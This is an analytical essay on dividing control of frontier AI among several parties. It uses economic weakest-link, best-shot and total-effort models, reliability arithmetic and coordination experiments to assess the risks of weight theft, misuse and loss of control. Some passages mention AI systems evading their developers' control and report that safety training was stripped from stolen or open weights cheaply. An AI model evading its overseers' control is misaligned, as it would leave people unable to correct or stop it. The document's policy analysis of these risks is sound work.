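# Spreading Control of Frontier AI Across Many Parties: Weakest-Link, Best-Shot and Total-Effort Models of Risk

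## What it means to spread control, and three ways efforts combine

Spreading control of frontier AI means dividing the power to build, hold or run the most capable AI models among several parties. Some favour it because they fear what one company or government could do if it alone controlled such models. Others oppose it because each additional party is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose a model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon. Whether the world is safer with one organisation or five in control of that model depends on the threat and on what the five hold.

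A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Legislators tend to go by the computing power used in training instead. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Holding a model therefore means holding a very large file, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterward, as it would be if someone stole plutonium.

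Economists would treat safety from such a model as a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a good is public if one party's use leaves no less for the rest and nobody can shut others out. Ocean fish stocks meet only the second condition because each catch leaves fewer fish, while a satellite network meets only the first because its owner can refuse access. A stable climate meets both. So does the absence of an engineered pandemic, which benefits every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Many parties' efforts thus combine into one level of safety that all of them share, and the effect of adding a party depends on how the efforts combine.

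### Four arrangements under one name

Several developers may each train their own model, which is roughly the present situation. Their models, staff, security and safety methods differ, so a fault in one model need not exist in another. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) forecasts that once some actors can build dangerously capable systems, more and more others will become able to do so unless someone works to prevent it.

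Several parties may instead hold full copies of one model. Cloud computing comes close to this. Customers can run Anthropic's model Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. They can also reach it through Amazon's Bedrock service, where Amazon's cloud division processes the data, according to *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic still operates the Azure version, and hosting a model does not necessarily let the host use it freely. But the weights are presumably stored in data centres run and defended by more than one company. Because each copy is the same model, any flaw in it is present in all of them.

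A developer can also let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional": a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer loses the ability to restrict access, watch how people use the model or withdraw it, and a repair reaches only those users who choose to install it. The researchers behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) add that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. At the frontier, "anyone" needs some qualification. Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also count the diffusion of power among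 the benefits of release. (Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open models itself.)

Finally, several parties may share control of one model, so that all of them must agree before anybody can run, change or release it. Critch and Krueger make a case for this kind of sharing in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They imagine two groups, each willing to expose the public to some risk for its own ends, such as a political agenda. If both groups help govern the same system, each has a reason to object to the risks the other wants to take, because a disaster would hurt them both. Critch and Krueger also suggest giving any one member of a governing committee the authority to start a shutdown. Their argument about the two groups is a thought experiment, and it works only if the groups want to take different risks, since neither will restrain the other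 from a risk that tempts them both.

A proposal to "share control of AI among five countries" could mean giving each country a copy of the model or one of five keys required to use it, and these have nearly opposite effects. Any country with a copy could misuse the model alone, whereas any country with a key could prevent its misuse.

### Theft, misuse and loss of control

Three threats recur in the debate. Theft means that someone copies the weights without permission. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause serious harm, whether they stole it, downloaded it or opened an account. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "loss of control scenario" for the extreme case, in which systems operate outside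 anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

California's legislators brought all three into the 2025 statute. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or copying of them, if it leads to death or injury, and must report loss of control if it does the same. The law also covers "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. The clause on weights does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anybody, even though the thief may already have everything needed to cause harm.

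An arrangement can matter a great deal for one threat and hardly at all for another. Publishing a model's weights removes the threat of theft, since nobody needs to steal them, but it also gives everyone the access that protection against theft was meant to prevent. Tse and colleagues discuss misuse and accidents at length but deliberately leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

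### Hirshleifer's three rules

Economists used to assume that a public good was simply the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Write $x_i$ for the effort of party $i$, with $n$ parties in all, and $X$ for the safety that everyone ends up with. Then the three rules are:

- weakest link: $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, so the party that does least decides;
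- best shot: $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, so the largest single effort decides;
- total effort: $X = x_1 + \dots + x_n$, so everything counts.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with a besieged city. If the city has one wall whose strength comes from the combined labour of its builders, its safety depends on total effort. If the wall's height varies and the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, its safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, its safety depends on the best shot.

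Suppose five parties make efforts of 2, 5, 5, 7 and 9, and then a sixth joins while the others carry on as before.

| Rule | Five parties | Sixth party with effort 1 | Sixth party with effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Total effort | 28 | 29 | 38 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a new developer can lower safety but never raise it, while under the best-shot rule the reverse is true. This difference explains most of the disagreement over how many developers there should be. People who focus on the most careless developer want few, and people who hope that somebody will find a solution want many.

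Real cases often fall between the pure rules, as Varian notes. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, gives a formula for some of them. Rank the efforts from smallest to largest and attach a weight to each:

$$X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If every weight is 1, this is the total-effort rule. If $w_1$ is 1 and the others are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that decline from the smallest effort upwards give the cases in between. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, the efforts of the five parties in the table combine to $2 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 5.75$. A formula like this might model the risk from a thief who usually finds the worst-guarded developer but sometimes settles for the second worst.

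Which rule applies depends on how the harm comes about. Even on the island, the weakest-link rule holds only where it is impossible or too expensive for an owner to wall off his own land. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident of Anarchia could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland border. On a square island with two owners, that takes three lengths of dyke instead of two and costs half as much again, but the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters to him.

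The same test works for AI. If a theft harmed only the developer that lost its weights, each developer could protect itself without relying on its rivals to be careful. But if the thief uses the weights to make a contagious pathogen, everyone is at risk, as on the island. Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences can limit the harm, as inland dykes would, but they are costly and incomplete. The rule therefore depends on the threat, not on AI as a technology or on which companies are involved. The same five developers can be under the weakest-link rule for one danger and the best-shot rule for another.

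Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to AI safety. They treat the development of common standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, and compare it with the campaign against ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming nations. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, since an outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders. The single-best-shot rule covers breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or in robustness, because others could adopt them once someone had made them.

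The paper sorts remedies only briefly, without a model or data, and offers the sorting more as a way of thinking than as a finding. Its placement of standards under total effort looks doubtful. Writing standards may well be a matter of total effort, but the paper warns that they may fail through "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If that happens, the most permissive jurisdiction determines how much the standards are worth, so compliance follows the weakest-link rule.

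### The attacker's side of the same rule

Theft and misuse involve an opponent who chooses where to strike. A defender who must hold every position faces a weakest-link problem, because the defense is only as good as its worst position. For the attacker the problem is best-shot, since one success is enough and failed attempts hardly matter. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes the IRA's message after it bombed the hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying and failed to kill her: "We only have to be lucky once."

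Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, model this contest. If the defender holds each target $i$ with probability $p_i$, he wins the whole contest with probability $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$; otherwise the attacker wins. Each additional target that he might lose lowers his chance of winning. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found that with enough fronts the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if he has the advantage on each front. In equilibrium he sometimes surrenders without making any effort. Both models have a single defender who pays to defend every target and bears the whole loss. Five rival developers have separate budgets and separate losses, so the results apply to them only partly.

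The exchange also works in the defenders' favour. When a plot has to get past a model's refusals, a laboratory supplier's checks and a police investigation, defence is a best-shot problem, because any one of them can stop the plot.

### Why a series system is not quite a weakest link

In engineering, a series system is one that fails if any part fails. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, combined engineers' work with economists' by treating reliability as a public good in series, parallel and summation systems. A series system resembles the weakest-link rule, but the two differ in what happens as the number of parties grows.

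On Anarchia, the sea reaches the same level at every dyke, so if all the dykes are three metres high, the island floods when the water passes three metres, whether there are two dykes or two hundred. Varian proves a version of this for parties who choose their own efforts, showing that if they are identical, reliability under the weakest-link rule is the same however many there are. Adding parties lowers reliability when some find effort more burdensome than others, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds it very burdensome. For example, if each party's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a single party's effort averages 5, while the lowest of five averages about 1.7.

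Now suppose that each dyke can also give way by itself, because of a burrowing animal or a patch of bad clay. Every extra dyke is then an extra chance of a flood, even if all of them are equally high and equally well built. This is a series system. If part $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the whole system survives with probability

$$R = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

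ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* gives an example of three subsystems in series, with reliabilities of 99.5%, 98.7% and 97.3% over a hundred hours. It quotes the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but the system's reliability is the product of the three figures, 95.55%, which is lower than that of its weakest subsystem.

Both patterns are plausible for AI developers. A spy agency that uses one technique against five equally secure companies is like the sea, because the technique will work against all of them or none. A bribed employee at one company and a badly configured server at another are more like burrows, because either can happen without the other.

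If five parties each have a 10% chance of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, the probability that none fails is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The chance that at least one fails is about 41%. The chance that all five fail is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$, or 0.001%. A system that fails only when every part has failed is called a parallel system. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* treats it as a special case of systems that work as long as at least a set number of their parts work.

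| Number of parties | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.00000001% |

Let "failing" mean giving in to someone who wants to turn the dangerous model into a weapon. If the five parties hold copies, one failure is enough and the risk is 41%, four times that of a single holder. If they hold keys and all five must turn theirs, the risk is 0.001%, about forty thousand times lower, even though the people are equally corruptible in both cases. To match a single holder with a 10% risk, each of five copy-holders would need a risk of about 2.1%, while each of five key-holders could have a risk as high as 63%. But if "failing" instead means being unreachable when the model urgently needs a repair that all five must approve, the key-holders face the 41% risk.

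Carlsmith argues that if safety takes a substantial degree of caution, more actors mean a higher risk of some failure, because even if many are careful enough, some plausibly will not be. He adds that the safety of different systems can be correlated without coordination, and that how far the argument applies to AI is an empirical question. If the five parties in the table always failed together, the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all fail would both be 10%, so neither copies nor keys would make any difference. The table also keeps each party's risk at 10% however many others there are, although a developer with four rivals may well take more care, or less, than it would alone.

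## What each rule does to the parties' incentives

How much care a developer takes depends partly on how much safety that care would add, given its rivals' choices. More effort adds little if a rival already provides enough safety for everyone, and nothing if overall safety depends on the least careful developer and a rival is doing far too little. Varian built a small model of these cases.

### The model, with five developers

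Each party $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$ and pays $c_i$ for every unit of it. The rule in force, written $F$, combines everybody's efforts into one level, and a function $P$ turns that level into the probability that nothing goes wrong. If nothing goes wrong, party $i$ gains $v_i$. Its expected payoff is

$$v_iP(F(x_1,\dots,x_n)) - c_ix_i.$$

Varian assumes that extra effort always raises $P$, but by less and less. A party on its own therefore keeps adding effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

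$$v_iP'(x_i) = c_i.$$

Economists call this the first-order condition. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$, so doubling a party's benefit from safety changes its behavior as much as halving its cost would.

Each party's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. It is a prediction of what self-interested parties will end up doing, and the outcome may be bad. The benchmark is the social optimum, the set of efforts that gives the parties the highest total payoff.

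Take five developers, A to E, who each value safety at 10 and differ only in their unit costs. Let $P = 1 - e^{-x}$. The first-order condition becomes $10e^{-x} = c$, so a developer on its own would choose an effort of $\ln(10/c)$ and end up with safety of $1 - c/10$. (The figures are invented, and "safety of 0.90" means a 90% chance that no disaster happens.)

| Developer | Unit cost | Effort it would choose alone | Resulting safety |
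|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.85 |
| C | 2 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| E | 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

### Who does the work

Under the total-effort rule, A makes all the effort. Suppose B starts with the 1.90 units it would choose alone. A wants a total of 2.30, so it adds the missing 0.40. But at a total of 2.30, B's last unit is worth less to B than the effort it takes, so B cuts back and A fills the gap again. This goes on until A makes all 2.30 units and the other four make none. Safety is then 0.90. The four free riders each get a payoff of 9, while A, the most conscientious developer, gets only 6.70 once its effort is subtracted.

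This extreme split depends on the assumption that a developer's hundredth unit of effort costs the same as its first. If the unit cost rose with effort, the other developers would do some of the work too. The work can also fall to a developer with a higher unit cost. A developer that values safety at 30 and has a unit cost of 2 has a value-to-cost ratio of 15, while one that values it at 10 and has a unit cost of 1 has a ratio of 10. The first developer will therefore do all the work, although the second could do it at half the cost.

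Under the weakest-link rule, a developer gains nothing by exceeding the lowest effort among the others, so it matches that effort, up to the level it would choose alone. Any common effort from zero to 0.69 is therefore an equilibrium. E will not go above 0.69, so nobody else will either, and safety can be at most 0.50. Zero is an equilibrium because one developer's effort has no effect when the others make none. All five prefer the equilibrium at 0.69, and Varian, like Hirshleifer before him, considers it the likely outcome.

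Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio doing all the work. That is one equilibrium, but the example has others. Suppose D is already making its 1.39 units, which gives everyone safety of 0.75. A would like 0.90, but under this rule A cannot add to D's work and would have to make all 2.30 units itself. That would leave A with 6.70, while relying on D gives it 7.5, so A does nothing. B or C could also end up as the provider. E could not, because A would rather do the work itself than accept safety of 0.50. A field can therefore end up relying on a mediocre provider because it acted first.

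When the parties are identical, nothing in the best-shot rule singles out one of them as the provider. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) extends Varian's analysis to computer networks whose users can also insure themselves. It describes identical players under best shot who swing endlessly between all protecting and all free riding, because each reacts to what the others have just done. An outcome with a single provider would be stable if the players could reach it, and the paper suggests side payments as one way to get there, at least in small groups. It also finds that a coordinator would help more under best shot than under the other two classic rules.

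| Rule | Safety at equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best shot | 0.75 to 0.90, depending on the provider | 0.98 |
| Weakest link | 0 to 0.50 | 0.76 |

The optima in the last column come from applying the same condition to the group. Together, the five developers value safety at 50. Under total effort or best shot, A can supply it at a cost of 1 per unit, so $50e^{-x} = 1$ and optimal safety is 0.98. Under the weakest-link rule, raising the minimum by one unit requires a unit from every developer, at a total cost of 12, so $50e^{-x} = 12$ and optimal safety is 0.76.

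Moving from 0.50 to 0.76 would cut E's payoff from 1.53 to 0.46, while the other four parties' combined payoff would rise by about 5.3. They could use some of that gain to compensate E or to lower its cost of safety. If they gave E tools that halved its unit cost to 2.5, the best equilibrium would rise to 0.75 without anyone having to force E.

Varian's social optimum counts only the parties themselves, which suits a team of system administrators better than AI developers. Most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill have no connection with the company whose model helped make it. If everyone outside the five companies values safety at 950, the weakest-link optimum rises from 0.76 to about 0.99, but the developers still stop at 0.50 or below because their own interests have not changed.

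### What happens when more parties join

Suppose a sixth developer, F, has a unit cost of 8. Under the weakest-link rule, safety in the best equilibrium drops from 0.50 to 0.20, because F would choose no more than 0.20. Under total effort, F free rides and safety doesn't change. If F's unit cost is 0.5 instead, total-effort safety rises to 0.95, and weakest-link safety stays at 0.50.

Varian generalises this by making each party's cost random. A larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost, so it does worse under the weakest-link rule. It is also more likely to include one with a very low cost, so it does better under total effort (his Fact 5). If unit costs in the example are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, average safety with $n$ developers is $n/(n+1)$ under total effort and at best $1/(n+1)$ under the weakest-link rule. Both are 0.50 with one developer.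 With five they are 0.83 and 0.17, and with ten they are 0.91 and 0.09.

None of this happens if the parties are identical. With any number of developers like A, safety is 0.90 under total effort, because together they supply what one would have supplied alone. The shortfall grows with the number of developers, however, because a larger group would benefit from more safety than it gets (Fact 6). Under the weakest-link rule there is no shortfall, because the 2.30 units that each developer can choose are also the social optimum, provided that nobody outside the group is at risk (Fact 7). So the incentive case against having many developers depends on the developers being different from one another. A new entrant is much more worrying if it is short of money or indifferent to the danger than if it resembles the existing companies.

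Facts 5 and 6 also depend on efforts adding up. In Grossklags and colleagues' version of total effort, protection depends on the average effort, as it would if an attacker tried to capture as many machines as possible one by one. In a group of $N$ players, each pays the full price of its own protection but receives only $1/N$ of the benefit. A player protects itself only if its expected loss is more than $N$ times the price, so a larger group does less even if its members are identical.

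### Who moves first

So far, the parties have chosen at the same time. Varian also considers two parties, A and B, who move in turn, with the second able to see what the first has done. Under total effort, if A goes first, it can make no effort and leave B to make 1.90 units. A's payoff then rises from 6.70 to 8.5, and safety falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If B goes first, it makes no effort, A does all the work, and safety stays at 0.90. Taking turns never improves safety under total effort and sometimes reduces it, so Varian advises letting the less motivated party go first.

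Under the weakest-link rule, it helps if the parties choose their effort one after the other. The first mover knows that the second will match it, up to the level the second would choose alone, so it has no reason to hold back for fear that the second will do less. The only equilibrium left is the best one. This gives some support to developers publishing their precautions before rivals decide on theirs, provided the rivals can check them. Publishing helps only where the danger follows the weakest-link rule, and it can encourage free riding where efforts add up.

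### Why weakest-link problems need a standard of care

Under total effort, the law could fix the shortfall by holding A strictly liable, which means A would pay for everyone else's losses after a disaster no matter how careful it had been. A would then act as if it valued safety at 50 and would raise safety to 0.98. The other developers, sure of full compensation, would make no effort, but that does not matter here because they make none at the social optimum.

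Under the weakest-link rule, a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and its zero effort sets the safety level for everyone. Varian concludes that strict liability is generally not adequate in this case and that the law needs a negligence rule. Under that rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only parties that fall short of it pay for the others' losses after a disaster.

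Suppose the court sets due care at the socially optimal effort, $x^*$, and party 2 meets it. Party 1 will not do more than $x^*$, because the extra effort would have no effect. If it does less, it bears party 2's losses as well as its own, so another unit of effort is worth $(v_1+v_2)P'(x_1)$ to it and costs it only $c_1$. At $x^*$ this benefit equals the joint cost, $c_1+c_2$, and below $x^*$ it is greater, so party 1 raises its effort to $x^*$.

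In the example, the standard would be 1.43 units. E prefers 0.69 and has a payoff of 0.46 if it complies. If it stays at 0.69, there is a 50% chance of a disaster for which it owes the others 40, and its expected payoff falls to about −18.5, so it complies. The weakest-link rule still allows worse equilibria, as Varian notes, but everyone knows from the legal standard which equilibrium to expect.

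A negligence rule also works under total effort and any other way of combining efforts, so a legislature need not decide which model fits a danger, but it does need to know roughly how much care is enough. The threat of liability weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. E complies because it could lose 40, but no company could pay for a pandemic. A standard that an inspector enforces before any harm occurs does not depend on what the company can pay.

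### Spending too much to avoid being last

The threat in this model does not react to what the developers do. Varian also analyzes an attacker who does react. The attack's success depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If effort is less burdensome for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is less burdensome for the attacker, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

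Attackers can also choose among victims. In the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues, the attacker always succeeds against whichever player has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. Each player then wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. This has no resting place in definite efforts, because whoever is last can escape by moving just ahead of someone else, who then has the same reason to move. The equilibrium that does exist is a mixed one, in which each player picks its effort at random, so that nobody can aim just above anybody else. Let $b$ be the price of full protection, $L$ the victim's loss and $p$ the chance that an attack comes. If insurance costs too much to be worth buying, the probability that a player's effort is at most $e$ is

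$$F(e) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{be}{pL}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

With five players, an expected loss of 10 for the victim and a price of 10 for full protection, the formula implies that each player spends 8 on average. The group therefore spends 40 in total, which only determines who suffers the loss of 10. Each player expects to be as badly off as if it had spent nothing and been the certain victim. A planner would leave one player exposed and give the others barely more protection, which would cost the group about 10 in all. A decoy computer with nothing of value on it, which security engineers call a honeypot, would be better still.

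Grossklags and colleagues also find overspending in a milder version of the game, where protection also makes an attack on the weakest player less likely to succeed. If protection costs no more than insurance, everyone buys full protection. The planner would do the same only if protecting all the players cost less than insuring one of them. The mixed equilibrium requires difficult calculations, and the paper mentions that economists are wary of assuming that people can detect and respond to random play. The pressure not to be the least protected is plausible even if players don't reach that equilibrium.

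For AI developers, the advice to sacrifice one player may fit a loss of trade secrets or reputation, but not a theft that endangers the public. Most thefts would probably do both kinds of harm. A developer is too careless because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders, but not wanting to be the company that lost its model makes it more careful. Rivalry over security could therefore improve security at the least secure developer, though it would be wasteful if only the companies had anything to lose.

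### What happened when people played these games

Varian's result for the weakest-link rule depends on the parties finding the best of many equilibria. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people do. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes their design and figures. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student earned, in dollars,

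$$0.20 \times \text{lowest effort in the group} - 0.10 \times \text{own effort} + 0.60.$$

Each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round the experimenters normally announced only the lowest choice. Everyone wanted the whole group to choose 7, and no one could gain by choosing a lower number when the others chose 7.

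The groups still failed to coordinate. First-round choices varied widely, then effort fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached an effort of 1. When the experimenters next made effort free, 84% chose 7 straight away and 96% reached it by the fifth round, so the students had clearly understood the game. That success did not help them when effort cost money again. Effort fell faster than before, with 84% choosing 1 within five rounds.

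Pairs playing for the same payoffs did much better if they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, choices showed no clear trend. Both the size of the group and the chance to build a relationship seem to matter.

High effort becomes riskier as the group grows. Suppose a student considers only 7 and 1. Choosing 7 brings 60 cents more than choosing 1 if everybody else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anybody chooses 1, so it is worth the risk only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student needs to be more than 50% sure of that partner. With four others, the student needs to be about 84% sure of each, and with fifteen, more than 95%. Crawford shows a similar effect in a simplified game with two effort levels. If people meet in random pairs, high effort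 is the better choice as long as at least half of the population chooses it. If they all play together, one person's low effort makes high effort a mistake for everyone else.

The incentive to contribute weakens further when people can protect themselves separately. In the weakest-link game of Grossklags and colleagues, suppose that the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 4 and full insurance costs 6. Players will contribute to the common protection only if the lowest contribution is at least two-thirds of the maximum. Below that, each player does better by insuring itself instead. A rumour that one player is about to drop out can be enough to make the others stop contributing.

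*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports results that at first seem more encouraging. Theory suggests that free riding should be rarest under the weakest-link rule, where shirking lowers the shirker's own safety, and most common under best shot. The experiments strongly confirmed this when subjects moved in turn, but found only partial progress towards the ideal when subjects chose simultaneously. This fits Varian's point about moving in turn. It is also compatible with the failures in Texas, where students did little because they feared that someone else would do little, rather than to free ride.

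If fear is the problem, communication should help. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) gave the same payoff table to groups of nine at the University of Pittsburgh. In eight sessions, each person could send a free, non-binding message before every round, naming an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. By the end, most of the group was choosing 7 in six of these eight sessions, compared with none of the four sessions without messages. In the groups without messages, about 80% of people chose 7 in the first round, but in three of the four groups one person chose 1, and the rest soon followed.

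Talk did not always work. One session with messages fell to the bottom and another settled in the middle, and in both many people announced 7 and then chose something lower. Average earnings in one of the two were $3.90, less than in any silent session. "Most of the group" is also a generous test of success when one person can spoil the result. Even so, average earnings in the six better sessions ranged from $7.26 to the maximum of $10.40, while no silent group averaged more than $4.90. Binding promises seem to do better than talk alone. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023), players could commit themselves step by step to what they had announced, and this produced higher payoffs than several kinds of non-binding communication.

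### From students to companies

These experiments show that people can fail at a weakest-link problem even when they understand it and have no conflict of interest. So if a group of AI developers does badly, the reason may not be greed or ignorance. Crawford considers the results easy to replicate and reports that the pattern persists or even gets stronger when people learn to anticipate it.

The student experiments are very weak evidence of how often a handful of large companies would fail. None of these weakest-link groups had five members. A group of five developers would fall between the fixed pairs, which mostly succeeded, and the groups of nine that could not talk, which did not. Companies also deal with each other for years and can talk, sign contracts, hire auditors and lobby for a law, which should make them better at the game than strangers who see one number after each round.

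In other respects, companies face a harder problem than the students did. The students learned the true minimum every time, while a developer may have little idea how good its rivals' security is. The students were also identical, which is the easy case according to Varian's results, and they were not competing. A student who chose 1 earned no more than if everyone had chosen 7, whereas a developer that skimps on safety may get a better model to market first. The students could also lose a few dollars and try again in the next round, but developers that learned by trial and error might have to live through a catastrophe to find out that one of them had been careless.

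The finding about cost may transfer best, because it does not depend on how well people read each other's intentions. Nearly everyone chose the highest effort when it was free, even in groups of 14 to 16. Sharing security tools and test methods with the developer that finds safety most expensive would also encourage higher effort, though the students' relapse suggests the help would have to continue.

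## Theft of model weights when several developers hold them

People who want few developers often base their case on the risk of theft. They argue that a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can choose which developer to attack, and that each further developer adds computers, buildings and employees through which the weights could leak. They conclude that everyone is safer when fewer organisations hold dangerous weights. Each step of this argument needs some qualification, and the conclusion also depends on how well the remaining organisation would guard its copy.

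### Is one stolen copy enough?

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost, along with the work of gathering data and improving training methods. The thief still needs computers to run the model and some knowledge of its structure, but RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

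The developer's safeguards offer little protection after a theft. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, described removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. His group had the weights because Meta publishes them, but a thief with stolen weights could do the same.

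If the thief posts the weights online or uses them to cause mass harm, the first theft does most of the damage, so the risk depends on the probability of at least one theft, not the expected number of thefts. A government with capable AI developers of its own might gain some months on its rivals by stealing the weights, and would have good reason to keep them secret, since terrorists could use them too. A later theft by a criminal group would then create a new danger, so the number of thefts would also matter.

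### How secure would a single project have to be?

A single project is an arrangement in which only one organisation in a country or bloc trains frontier models. Suppose that $n$ developers each have a probability $p$ of losing their weights in a given year, independently of one another, and that a single project would have a probability $q$. Then the single project is safer only if

$$q < 1-(1-p)^n.$$

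If five developers each have a 2% chance a year of having their weights stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%. A single project could be more than four times as likely to lose its weights as any one of the five, and theft would still be less likely overall. If the single project's risk were also 2% a year, the chance of a theft within ten years would be 18%, compared with 64% for the five developers.

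The risk of theft varies between developers, and the least secure one can account for most of the total. A policy that considers only the number of developers would miss this. If four developers each have a 1% risk and a fifth has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft is 13.5%. Shutting down one of the first four lowers it only to 12.7%, while shutting down the fifth lowers it to 3.9%. Reducing the fifth developer's risk to 1% does almost as well, lowering the chance to 4.9%.

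The number of developers matters most when each theft has a moderate chance of success. An attacker with a one-in-three chance of stealing from each of five developers has an 87% chance of getting at least one model. If the chance is 90% for each developer, merging them into one equally secure project still leaves a 90% risk of theft.

A merger within one bloc also leaves developers outside it whose weights could be stolen. If seven developers worldwide each face an independent 2% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 13.2%. Merging five of them into one project with the same 2% risk leaves three holders and lowers that chance to 5.9%.

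### What a merger would change

The break-even formula treats $p$ and $q$ as given, but the merger itself would affect $q$. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation updated in 2025 and describes as a rough research note. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

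A single project would probably have fewer security systems that could fail than several projects would, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one of several projects, and probably closer access to the government's best protection. These advantages would make the weights harder to steal. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so rival states might put more effort into attacking it and might start earlier, before its defences were ready.

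Merging organisations reduces only some of what an attacker can exploit. The number of separate security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of employees and buildings grows with total size. A single project that became much larger than the companies it replaced could therefore be easier to steal from than all of them together.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year every organisation has a 1% chance of a theft through a fault in its systems, and every employee has a one-in-200,000 chance of being the source of one. Five developers with 10,000 employees between them have a combined annual risk of 9.5%. Merging them into one project with the same 10,000 employees lowers the risk to 5.8%, because the merger removes four sets of systems but no people. If the project then grows to 20,000 employees, its risk rises to 10.4%, higher than that of the five developers.

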